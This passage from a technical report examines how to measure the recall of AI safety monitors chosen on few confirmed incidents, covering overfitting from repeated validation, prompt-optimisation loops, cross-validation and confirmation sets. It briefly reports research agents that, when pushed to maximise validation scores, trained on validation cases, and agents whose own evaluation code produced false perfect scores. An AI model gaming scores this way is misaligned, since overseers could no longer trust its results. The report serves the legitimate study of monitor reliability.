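These margins are worst-case guarantees. A wide margin means that the theory can't rule out an error that large, not that such an error is likely. With a few dozen or a hundred cases, the guarantees are little help in estimating how much a typical developer has overfitted.

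They also assume that the developer learns about the hidden cases only from answers to the permitted questions. If the developer reads the transcripts that a monitor misjudged and rewrites its prompt to fix the errors, the count of bits no longer applies, because those transcripts have become training data.

### When is it better to split the data?

The simplest alternative is to divide the labelled cases into batches and use each batch once. Every score is then unbiased, but each batch is small. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) considerably improved the worst-case guarantees for noisy answers, but found that even the improved guarantees beat splitting only when both the dataset and the number of questions are large.

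The next table applies the published formulas to the case of a developer who tests 50 candidates and wants to know each one's true accuracy to within 10 points, with 95% confidence overall. For methods that reveal only whether a candidate passed, failed or improved, the guarantee limits the gap between the hidden score and the true accuracy.

| Method | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| Fix all 50 candidates in advance | 380 |
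| Reveal only pass or fail, and stop at the first pass | 380 |
| One-bit Ladder with up to seven improvements | 1,100 |
| Four planned rounds, with a fresh batch for each | 1,500 |
| A fresh batch for every candidate | 19,000 |
| Noisy answers, with the improved guarantee | 24,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of one | 1.3 million |

With 100 candidates, adding noise to the answers becomes the better option, needing about 33,000 cases compared with about 41,000 for separate batches. Neither is realistic for a developer with a few dozen confirmed incidents. Revealing less or planning the work in rounds saves far more cases than adding noise.

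Rogers and colleagues also propose a method called Guess and Check, which penalizes the developer mainly for overfitting that actually occurs. It divides the data into a part for making guesses and a hidden part for checking them. For each question, the developer guesses the answer and a margin of error, using any technique. If the hidden cases support the guess, the developer can use it. If they don't, the method gives a rounded answer from the hidden cases and tests later guesses more strictly.

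In their simulations, this method handled roughly 100 times as many questions as the best worst-case guarantee for noisy answers allows, and it beat splitting for datasets of at least 2,000 cases. In one run with 30,000 cases and 40,000 questions, only four guesses failed the check. But most questions in these tests didn't depend on earlier answers, and the researchers tuned each method for that pattern. A developer who responds to every score would probably fail more checks, and would need more cases to get the same margins.

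## How much overfitting from repeated use has been observed?

The majority-vote attack shows how much repeated use can inflate a score, but few developers work that way. In ordinary practice, researchers have reused some large benchmarks for years with little sign of overfitting, while automatic searches on 16 cases have overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. The number of cases explains much of this difference, and access to the individual cases also matters.

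### Benchmarks that held up

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are labelled image datasets with evaluation sets of 10,000 and 50,000 images. Researchers have compared image classifiers on them for years, and often saw how earlier models scored before designing their own. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). According to a summary by Bertran and colleagues, accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over. If researchers had mainly fitted their models to the old images, those improvements should have disappeared on the new ones. The drop therefore probably came mostly from differences between the old and new images.

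In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. They compared the public leaderboard, which entrants could respond to throughout each competition, with the final ranking, which used separate cases.

Some of this robustness comes from the size of the test sets. A classifier with 90% accuracy has a sampling error of 0.3 points on 10,000 images. Choosing the best of 1,000 equally good classifiers with independent errors would inflate its score by about 1 point. Size isn't a complete explanation, because adaptive reuse can inflate scores more, as Dwork and colleagues showed in a simulation with random labels.

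Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed another explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Competing models tend to give the same answers to the same cases, so their scores differ less by chance. They proved tighter limits on overfitting for models that often agree. In the same year, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt showed that reusing a test set does less harm when each case has many possible labels. This helps monitors less than ImageNet models, because a monitor usually chooses between two labels and ImageNet has 1,000.

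### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested a third explanation, that good strategies are simple. If a successful strategy can be described in a few words, the description can hold little information about the chance features of one validation set.

Their experiments used AI research agents on eight datasets, with tasks ranging from predicting income to training language models. An "explorer" agent edited training code for up to several hundred rounds and saw its validation score after each. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A "reproducer" agent then trained a model from that prompt and the training data, without seeing the explorer's code or the validation set.

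The explorers reached 41 new best scores. For 38 of them, the reproducer's model came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the short prompts left out important details. Reproducers with a blank prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information. The explorers' validation scores also stayed close to their scores on held-out cases for all eight datasets, each of which had at least 5,000 validation cases.

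The researchers then tried to cause overfitting. They told agents that their sole objective was to maximise validation performance and let them open the validation cases. They also shrank the validation set in five of the eight tasks, to as few as 200 images for CIFAR-10, and added wrong labels in two. On 38 of the 102 occasions when an agent reached a new best result, validation performance was more than 10% better than held-out performance.

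The agents achieved this mainly by training on the validation cases, which they did in every task, including the three whose validation sets had stayed the same size. Access to the cases and pressure to score well can therefore cause overfitting even on a large set, although the experiment can't separate their effects.

In all 38 of these instances, and in 6 of the other 64, prompts of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the explorer's result. This supports the simplicity explanation less than it may seem to, because the reproducer had no validation cases to train on, so the trick would probably have failed even with a much longer prompt.

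Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, also found small gaps when agents saw only validation scores. They ran six research agents three times on each of 18 tasks, with 100 steps per run. On a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best possible scores, validation and test improvements differed by an average of 0.025 to 0.045, depending on the agent. These averages ignore the direction of the difference, so validation scores probably overstated improvement by less than this. But the real improvements were also modest, at 0.13 to 0.19, so the gaps were 13% to 30% as large as the improvements.

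### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Small validation sets give very different results. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models improve their own instructions on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question", and repeated these steps for 20 rounds:

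1. Show the model its current instruction and four cases that it got wrong.
2. Ask it for four rewrites.
3. Score the rewrites on the selection set.
4. If the best rewrite beats the current instruction, adopt it.

The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 cases and stayed the same throughout a run. The four mistakes came from a separate pool, so the model never saw the selection cases when it wrote new instructions. The researchers measured true performance on 600 held-out cases. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times.

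The table shows, in percentage points, how far the final instruction's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy and how much held-out accuracy had improved.

| Task and model size | Inflation, 16 cases | Inflation, 64 cases | Inflation, 256 cases | Real gain, 16 cases | Real gain, 64 cases | Real gain, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
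| TREC, 7 billion parameters | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

Inflation fell sharply in every row as the selection set grew, though on Banking77 the difference between 16 and 256 cases narrowly missed statistical significance. Real gains increased on TREC but not on the other two tasks. With 16 cases from Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during a run while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

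Inflation grew as the loop reused the cases. With 16 cases, it averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds, 11.8 over the next seven and 13.6 over the last ten. With 256 cases, it was still only 1.7 points in the last ten rounds. These figures subtract the chance inflation in the starting instruction's score.

The loop inflated scores far less than it could have. It tried up to 80 rewrites. If all of them had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, choosing the best on 16 cases would have inflated its score by about 30 points. A majority-vote attack with 80 guessers would have inflated the score by about 46 points. The actual inflation was smaller partly because most rewrites were poor. In separate runs where the researchers scored every rewrite on held-out cases, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction, depending on the task and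 model.

Another possible reason is what Hu and Tang call lock-in. An instruction selected partly by luck has a high score that later rewrites must beat on the same cases. With 16 cases, the measured improvement was too high by an average of 9.1 points for rewrites adopted in the first round and 5.2 points for those that replaced an already selected instruction.

Lock-in may block some real improvements, but it can also protect against harmful changes. In a small exploratory test on TREC, the researchers drew a new set of 64 cases every round. The loop adopted twice as many rewrites as when it reused one set, but its real gain was 14.4 points rather than 21.3. When most rewrites are harmful, each new set gives another harmful one a chance to be adopted by luck. With only three runs per method, this is weak evidence that reuse was better here.

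The researchers also ran the loops with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction. These results may be more relevant to developers who already have a decent monitor. With 16 cases, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 cases, the reported gains averaged 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. The researchers added half of these runs after seeing the first results, so the exact figures are less reliable than those in the table.

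Scoring the starting and final instructions on a separate set of 64 cases removed the average bias. For loops with 16 selection cases, this reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which was still about as large as the average real gain.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If small sets let too many lucky rewrites through, a stricter acceptance rule might help. Hu and Tang compared their loop, which accepts any measured improvement, with three alternatives:

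- A significance test accepts a rewrite only if its advantage would be unlikely to arise by chance.
- Select-then-confirm chooses the best rewrite on half of the cases and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule combines the measured improvements with evidence from earlier runs about how good rewrites tend to be, and accepts the best one only if its expected improvement is positive.

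None of the alternative rules did better than simple acceptance over whole runs. With 16 cases, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could easily be chance. The significance test accepted only 3 rewrites in 32 runs, compared with 69 under simple acceptance, so it missed 7.4 points of real improvement on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

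The stricter rules did help when the researchers tested single decisions on fresh cases. With 16 cases, simple acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28. The Bayesian rule avoided losses mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. Over a whole run, lock-in may already make simple acceptance cautious enough that extra caution mostly blocks useful changes, though the experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

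### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested the two automatic prompt optimisers that Storf and colleagues had used on monitors. One of them, GEPA, uses a model's mistakes on training cases to write new instructions, then returns the version with the highest validation score. With 16 validation cases from TREC, the average reported gain was 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. With 256 cases, the reported gain was about 2 points too low.

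The two versions also differed in how many candidates GEPA could build. Both had a budget of 2,250 evaluations, which allowed 91 candidates with the small set but only 9 with the large one. The small set made the estimate of the gain much less accurate, but the real gains were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. The extra search seems to have made up for the noisier choice.

MIPROv2 proposes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. The list was almost the same with either validation set, which makes the comparison fairer. On TREC, the larger set raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points. On Banking77 with 16 cases, MIPROv2 reported a gain of 5.0 points but accuracy actually fell by 1.6, an overstatement of about 7 points. With 256 cases, the overstatement was 2.4 points. There were only five runs for each size, so the difference between the two overstatements could be due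 to chance.

In three of the ten runs with 16 cases, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the original instruction. A monitor developer whose validation set contains few incidents could face the same problem, because many monitors may catch the same number of them.

### A search that reached almost zero error

In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) describe a search that overfitted almost completely. Their benchmark measures how quickly and cheaply AI agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Running every task is expensive, so they asked a coding agent to find a way to predict a model's full score from only 32 of 107 tasks.

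The coding agent had the results of six models. It could change how it chose the tasks and how it predicted the full score from them. For each method it proposed, the researchers fitted the method to five models, measured the error on the sixth, and repeated this for all six. The agent received only the resulting validation error before it tried again.

Over 34 methods, validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while error on a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, rose from 3.90 points to 4.00. The validation set had 107 tasks but only six models, and each model counts as one case when predicting a new model's score. A single unseen model gives only a rough idea of the error on others, but a method with a true error near 0.01 would be very unlikely to miss this model by 4 points.

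### Separating the search from the final choice

A developer can use one set of cases to guide the search and another to choose among the candidates it produces. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested this with a research agent that competes in Kaggle-style tasks. They used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and the remaining 10% to choose the final solution. The agent saw its scores on the search cases but not their labels.

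When agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, performance peaked early and then got worse. A fixed, hidden evaluation prevented this and raised the average leaderboard position by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72 hours.

Making the final choice on a separate set of untouched cases gave almost the same test performance as making it on the search cases, and performance kept rising either way. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not from memorising validation data.

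That noise can still inflate the selected candidate's score. If every candidate gets its own random validation split, one can win because its split was easy. Testing all candidates on the same cases removes this advantage, since an easy set then raises every candidate's score. The researchers also found bugs in agents' own evaluation code that produced perfect scores, which would mislead the search regardless of the validation set's size.

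A later test found no clear benefit from hidden validation. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave a coding agent 12 hours to make several independent attempts at each task. The gap they measured between the best submission and the one with the highest validation score corresponds to regret. A shared, hidden validation set reduced this gap from 5.4 to 4.5 percentile points, but the chosen submission's rank fell from 62.6 to 61.6. Both differences were well within the uncertainty.

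The result was probably weaker for two reasons. The attempts didn't learn from one another's scores, so the hidden set had less repeated use to protect against, and setting cases aside left the agent with less training data. Another method gave every attempt the same starting files and validation procedure. It cut regret to 2.0 points, but mostly because the best available submission got worse. The chosen submission ranked no higher than before.

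These experiments measured how well the agents chose, so they don't show that developers can estimate performance without a separate set. A developer might choose the same monitor without that set but still need cases that weren't used to choose it to estimate its recall.

### Which explanation fits best?

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the number of cases, because Hu and Tang varied it while keeping the rest of their loop the same. Average inflation over the last ten rounds was 13.6 points with 16 cases and 7.2 with 64, which is close to the halving expected if inflation, like sampling error, shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. By the same rule, inflation would be about 9 points with 40 cases, although it could be very different on tasks with different candidates.

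Access to individual cases can lead to overfitting even on a large validation set, as it did when agents trained on the validation data. Hu and Tang's main experiment showed that small sets can be overfitted without that access.

Simple prompts can still overfit a small validation set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt can carry about 500 bits, far more than the 40 bits needed to record the correct answers to 40 yes-or-no cases. Hu and Tang requested instructions under 120 words, and scores were still badly inflated. Even with 5,000 cases, the basic bound from Bertran and colleagues allows an error of about 20 points for a 32-token prompt. They acknowledge that this bound is loose, since real strategies use only a small fraction of possible prompts. Their results make simplicity a plausible reason why large benchmarks hold up, but they don't provide a useful guarantee.

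The effect of similarity is harder to judge because none of the 2026 experiments varied it separately. Rewrites of a single instruction probably share many mistakes, which should reduce inflation, but Hu and Tang's loops still had large errors with 16 cases.

### Monitors chosen on dozens of positives

A developer with 40 confirmed incidents and thousands of harmless transcripts measures recall on a small validation set and the false positive rate on a large one. Repeated use should bias the false positive estimate only slightly, unless someone tunes the monitor to individual transcripts. The developer should expect the recall estimate to be much less reliable, because the set of incidents is closer in size to those in Hu and Tang's experiments.

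Candidate monitors that share a model or a prompt are somewhat protected against overfitting because they are similar, but a pool that mixes different models has less of this protection. Monitors also lack the protection that comes from having many possible labels, and a short prompt doesn't prevent overfitting when the validation set has so few positives.

Developers also tend to look at individual cases, as Storf and colleagues did when they refined their monitors on sets with 500 positives. If a set has only 40 positives and the monitor catches 32, a developer could add a sentence to the prompt about each of the eight it missed. The new prompt might then catch all 40 but no more new incidents than the old one.

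None of the small-set experiments involved monitoring for harmful behaviour, so the size of the inflation for real monitors is uncertain. It could be lower than 9 points if one candidate is far better than the rest, or higher if the developer writes instructions for individual incidents, which the models in Hu and Tang's main experiment could not do.

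## What can cross-validation do when there is too little data to set aside?

A developer with 40 confirmed incidents could keep 20 as a confirmation set. That would leave only 20 for training and choosing monitors, and the winner's measured recall would still have a typical error of about 9 percentage points. Cross-validation uses all 40 incidents for both training and testing, and it gives a useful estimate of how well a training method works. But if the developer picks the monitor with the best cross-validated score and reports that same score, the reported score is inflated again. Removing this inflation requires a second layer of cross-validation, which measures how well the developer's selection procedure works rather than how good the final monitor is.

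### How k-fold cross-validation works

Suppose the developer wants to train a probe on 40 incidents and 2,000 harmless transcripts. Cross-validation with five folds works as follows:

1. Divide the cases at random into five equal groups, or folds, each with 8 incidents and 400 harmless transcripts.
2. Train a probe on four of the folds and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each fold has served once as the test fold.
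4. Average the five results.
5. Train the final probe on all the cases.

The recall estimate uses all 40 incidents, and the developer never tests a probe on an incident that helped to train it. But the developer doesn't test the final probe. The estimate is the average recall of five other probes, each trained on 32 incidents instead of 40, so it tends to be slightly too low.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for linear regression fitted by least squares, this average is a better estimate of the average error of models trained on many different datasets than of the error of the one model the analyst ends up with. In that setting, two analysts with the same inputs but independently drawn outcomes could swap their cross-validation results, and each would estimate their own model's error just as well as before. A cross-validated recall of 80% therefore means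 that this way of training probes, with about this many incidents, produces a recall of about 80% on average, though the final probe's recall may be higher or lower.

### Why the margin of error is hard to estimate

Treating the individual test results from cross-validation as independent can make the margin of error too narrow. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 cases, 1,000 features and 10 folds, 90% intervals calculated this way missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

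The test results aren't independent because each case is a test case in one round and a training case in all the others. With five folds, one misleading incident can make four probes worse. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that the variance of the average has three parts:

variance = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each fold and σ² is the variance of a single test result. The covariance between two results is ω if they come from the same fold and γ if they come from different folds. The simple method includes only the σ²/n term. With 40 incidents in folds of 8, the weights on σ², ω and γ are 1/40, 7/40 and 32/40, so even small covariances matter. If both covariances are 3% of σ², the true variance is more than twice what the simple method gives.

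It isn't possible to isolate these covariances using a single run of cross-validation. An estimate has to use products of pairs of results, and the expected value of each product is a covariance (or σ², when a result is multiplied by itself) plus the square of the unknown average error. To match the formula, the total weights on the three kinds of product must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These add up to 1, but they would have to add up to 0 to cancel out the unknown average. No weights can meet both conditions, so no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every kind of data, as Bengio and Grandvalet proved. Repeating the procedure with new random folds doesn't solve the problem, because the cases are the same.

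The theorem doesn't rule out good approximations. Bates and colleagues developed one that repeats cross-validation within parts of the data to see how much the results vary. Its confidence intervals had roughly the right coverage in many of their tests. They call it nested cross-validation, but that name usually refers to a different method, described below, that corrects for selection.

### Trained probes and fixed prompts

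Most of this does not apply to a monitor that consists of a fixed model and a fixed prompt. There is nothing to train, so the monitor gives the same verdict on an incident whichever fold it is in. If the monitor catches 7, 5, 8, 6 and 6 incidents in five folds of 8, its average recall is 80%, the same as 32 out of 40. The ordinary margin of error for 40 incidents applies, provided the incidents are independent.

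Cross-validation adds nothing when a developer compares 50 fixed prompts. The prompt with the best cross-validated recall is the one that caught the most incidents overall, so its score is as inflated as it would be without cross-validation.

A prompted monitor counts as trained if the developer uses the labelled cases to set its alarm threshold or puts some of them in the prompt as examples. The developer then has to repeat those steps in each round using only the training folds.

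### Choosing by the cross-validated score

According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one. Using the same scores for both inflates the estimate of the chosen model's performance.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) measured this bias on simulated data with no real pattern. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, and each sample had 6,000 features representing gene activity. The features had the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

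For each dataset, the researchers tried many settings of two kinds of classifier, shrunken centroids and support vector machines, and kept the setting of each with the lowest cross-validated error. Those lowest errors averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for support vector machines, about 12 and 8 points below the true error of 50%. For both classifiers, the estimate was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

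Each test fold was kept out of the training, but all of the folds helped to choose the setting. Varma and Simon argue that choosing settings is a kind of training and belongs inside each round. The same goes for choosing features. They cite earlier work in which researchers used all the samples to pick the most informative genes before cross-validating. The resulting error estimates were close to zero even when the classes didn't differ. For a probe, the layer to read and the alarm threshold should also be chosen inside each round.

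The inflation can be much smaller with more data and fewer choices. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned two settings of a classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, with training sets of 140 to 1,300 cases. Tuning once on all the data, instead of separately in each round, made the error look 0.02 to 1.2 points lower. Even this reduction was often as large as the difference between competing learning methods.

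### When more tuning makes the choice worse

Cawley and Talbot also showed that tuning can overfit the cross-validated score, so that the score keeps improving while the model gets worse. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases and tuned a classifier on each one to minimise its error in four-fold cross-validation. On average, the cross-validated error fell throughout tuning, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

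Another test compared a simple version of the classifier with a flexible version that had a separate setting for every feature. The flexible version could do everything the simple one could, so with perfect tuning it would never have been worse. It had a better tuning score on most of the 13 benchmarks, but its test error was significantly higher on most of them and significantly lower on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features, the flexible version had the better tuning score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple one.

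Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed published tuning runs from seven studies to check how often this happens in practice. The leader, meaning the configuration with the best validation score so far, changes during a run. The researchers define overtuning as the test error of the final leader minus the lowest test error of any leader during the run. It is never larger than regret, which also compares the final leader with configurations that never led.

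About 60% of runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the chosen configuration was worse than the default or the first one tried, so not tuning would have been better. Because these shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning could have improved the test score by less than 0.001, the share of all runs in which tuning did harm may be higher or lower than 10%. The results varied widely between studies. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs.

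One of the seven studies had varied the validation method systematically, with 500 configurations in each run. The table gives Schneider and colleagues' estimates for a linear classifier tuned for accuracy on 500 cases:

| Validation method | Inflation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 80%, validate on 20% | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

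Cross-validation reduces both inflation and regret, largely because all 500 cases contribute to the score instead of 100. So it is a better way to choose trained monitors than a single small split, though the winning score still needs correcting. Inflation and regret were both higher for more flexible classifiers.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation puts the whole selection process inside each round. Suppose the developer has 40 incidents and 50 probe designs, which differ in the layer they read and how they are trained. The developer would do the following, dividing up the harmless transcripts in the same way:

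1. Divide the incidents into five outer folds of 8.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other 32 incidents into four inner folds of 8.
3. Cross-validate all 50 designs on the inner folds and choose the one with the best score.
4. Train that design on all 32 incidents and test it on the 8 set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer folds, then average the five test results.
6. Run the same selection process once more on all 40 incidents to get the final probe.

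Steps 2 to 5 require training 1,005 probes, which is practical because probes are small. Suppose that every design has a true recall of 80% and that their errors are independent. One set of results might look like this:

| Outer round | Winning design | Incidents caught in inner folds | Incidents caught in outer fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 30 of 32 | 6 of 8 |
| 2 | F | 31 of 32 | 7 of 8 |
| 3 | C | 30 of 32 | 5 of 8 |
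| 4 | A | 30 of 32 | 7 of 8 |
| 5 | C | 29 of 32 | 7 of 8 |

The winning designs' inner scores average 94%, but the designs caught only 32 of the 40 incidents (80%) in the outer folds. As with a confirmation set, the incidents in each outer fold were not used to choose the design tested on them.

Varma and Simon found that nested cross-validation removed the optimism in their simulations. On the data with no real pattern, the average nested estimate for shrunken centroids was 54.2%, slightly above the true error of 50%. This is probably because leaving out one sample makes its class the smaller one, 19 against 20, which tilts the classifier toward the wrong answer. Varma and Simon attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the reason, because any classifier would have an error of 50% on such data, however many samples it had.

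In the example above, the 80% is an estimate for the selection process rather than for the final probe. Three different designs won at least one round, and the final probe could use any of them or a fourth. The developer has no unused incidents left to test it on. A confirmation set would test the monitor that the developer plans to use.

The size of this gap depends on the pool. In the earlier pool of 50 fixed monitors with a spread of 5 points, the winner's true recall averages 86%. Nested cross-validation would average about half a point lower, because each round chooses a monitor using only 32 incidents. But the true recall of the monitor that wins on a particular set typically differs from the 86% average by about 4 points, and the cross-validation estimate also has a sampling error of at least 5 points.

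If the monitors are fixed and the same one wins all five rounds, its results on the outer folds add up to its score on all 40 incidents, the same score the developer would have reported without nesting. A monitor that wins every round partly by luck therefore keeps its inflated score. Nested cross-validation still does not overestimate performance on average over many sets of incidents, because its result tends to be too low when different monitors win different rounds.

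The method also corrects only for choices the developer can repeat in every round. A program that rewrites prompts automatically can start from scratch on each set of 32 incidents, but a person who has read all 40 transcripts while writing the prompts can't write new ones without being influenced by the transcripts held out in that round.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) compared up to 340 modelling methods for predicting each of 484 outcomes in the lives of teenagers and their families. They used nested cross-validation, with five outer and five inner folds, to avoid the winner's curse. Because they also refined the methods as they went along, they developed everything on half of the 4,242 families and kept the other half for a single final run.

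### Is nesting worth the trouble?

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that nested cross-validation is usually unnecessary if the goal is only to choose a good classifier. They compared 12 learning algorithms on 115 datasets. For each dataset, they used half of the cases to choose one algorithm by nested cross-validation and one by ordinary cross-validation, then measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half. They repeated this with six random splits.

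The two methods chose the same algorithm 62% of the time, compared with 8% expected by chance. When they disagreed, the average gap in accuracy between their choices was smaller than the ordinary error in estimating either one's accuracy.

So nesting did little to reduce regret, but it still matters for the reported score, which ordinary cross-validation inflates. It also matters to researchers who want to know which algorithm is better in general. Ordinary cross-validation put gradient boosting first by average rank, while nested cross-validation put it third. Wainer and Cawley suggest that gradient boosting gained more from overfitting because it had one more setting to tune than the algorithms ranked closest to it. They are less confident about comparisons between algorithms with very different numbers of settings, like the simple and flexible classifiers in Cawley and Talbot's experiment.

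Selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report a similar result for probes that detect whether a language model's answer is correct. They used nested cross-validation to check the choice of layer and number of dimensions. The bias in AUROC was +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another, which they call negligible. Selection alone would normally push both figures in the same direction, so at least one probably reflects something else, such as noise. Their main dataset had 817 questions, and probes on neighbouring layers probably make many of the same mistakes, so a developer comparing 50 varied monitors on 40 incidents shouldn't expect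 such a small bias.

### Keeping related cases together

Random folds work only if the cases are unrelated. A developer might generate several transcripts from one scenario, or collect many attacks that one model produced with one method. If some of these related cases end up in the training folds and others in the test fold, a probe can score well by recognising details they share.

Assigning whole groups to folds keeps related examples together. Cho and colleagues put all the answers to a question in the same fold, because their dataset has both correct and incorrect answers to each question. A random split could have put one answer to a question in the training folds and another in the test fold.

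The right grouping depends on what will be new when the monitor is in use. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a classifier for recordings of brain activity. If doctors will use it on new patients, all the recordings from one patient must stay in the same fold. Repeating a random split many times can give very consistent results, but they will still be wrong for this purpose.

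Suppose a developer's 40 incidents come from five attack families, with 8 incidents in each. With random folds, the training folds contain on average nearly six of the seven other incidents from each test incident's family. The result estimates how well a probe will detect further attacks from families in its training data. If the developer leaves out a whole family each time, the result estimates how well the probe will detect a new kind of attack, which is usually harder.

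A probe can score much higher on new questions from its training dataset than on a different dataset. When Cho and colleagues trained and tested probes on different questions from the same dataset, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the language model. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the range was 0.39 to 0.66, never much better than guessing. Both ranges are correct, but the higher one would badly mislead a developer worried about unfamiliar attacks.

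Grouping also matters when the developer is choosing among fixed prompts. A prompt with a sentence about deleting log files may score best because it catches all 8 incidents in that family. With random folds, log deletion is nearly always present in both the selection cases and the test cases, so the prompt's advantage looks general. If the developer leaves out the whole family, the prompt is selected in that round only if it scores best on the other four families. In nested cross-validation, the inner folds usually need the same grouping as the outer ones. Otherwise, the developer selects monitors for recognising familiar families and then tests them on unfamiliar ones.

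With only five families, the average recall can hide a serious weakness. A probe that catches every incident in four families and none in the fifth has an average recall of 80%, the same as a probe that misses 20% of the incidents in each family. The developer needs the recall for each family to tell the two probes apart.

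## How can the score of a chosen evaluator be corrected?

Nested cross-validation estimates how well a selection method works, but a developer that has already picked a monitor needs a corrected score for that monitor. Corrections differ in how many labelled cases they use up, how much the developer has to assume about the candidates, and whether they give only a best guess or a range with a guarantee.

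### Holding back a confirmation set

With 50 monitors and 40 incidents, the developer could choose a monitor using 20 incidents and test it on the other 20. This method requires fewer assumptions than any other correction. The test score is unbiased no matter how the developer chose the monitor, even after weeks of rewriting prompts, as long as the 20 test incidents did not influence the choice.

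The main drawback is a less precise estimate. If the chosen monitor catches 16 of the 20 attacks, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The monitor might therefore miss anywhere from about 6% to 44% of attacks.

Choosing on fewer incidents also makes the choice worse. In the pool with a 5-point spread, the winner's true recall averages about 86% when the developer chooses on all 40 incidents and about 84% when it chooses on 20. The loss can be much greater. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated a job-training trial at 13 sites and found that using only half of the data to pick the best site lowered the chosen site's true effect by over 25% on average.

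A confirmation set also works only once. If the developer tests three equally good finalists on the 20 held-back incidents and reports the best result, that result is about 7 points too high.

### Cross-fitting in OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

Like selecting monitors, selecting test cases can distort a score. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how this happened at OpenAI when they were measuring monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from information such as its written reasoning.

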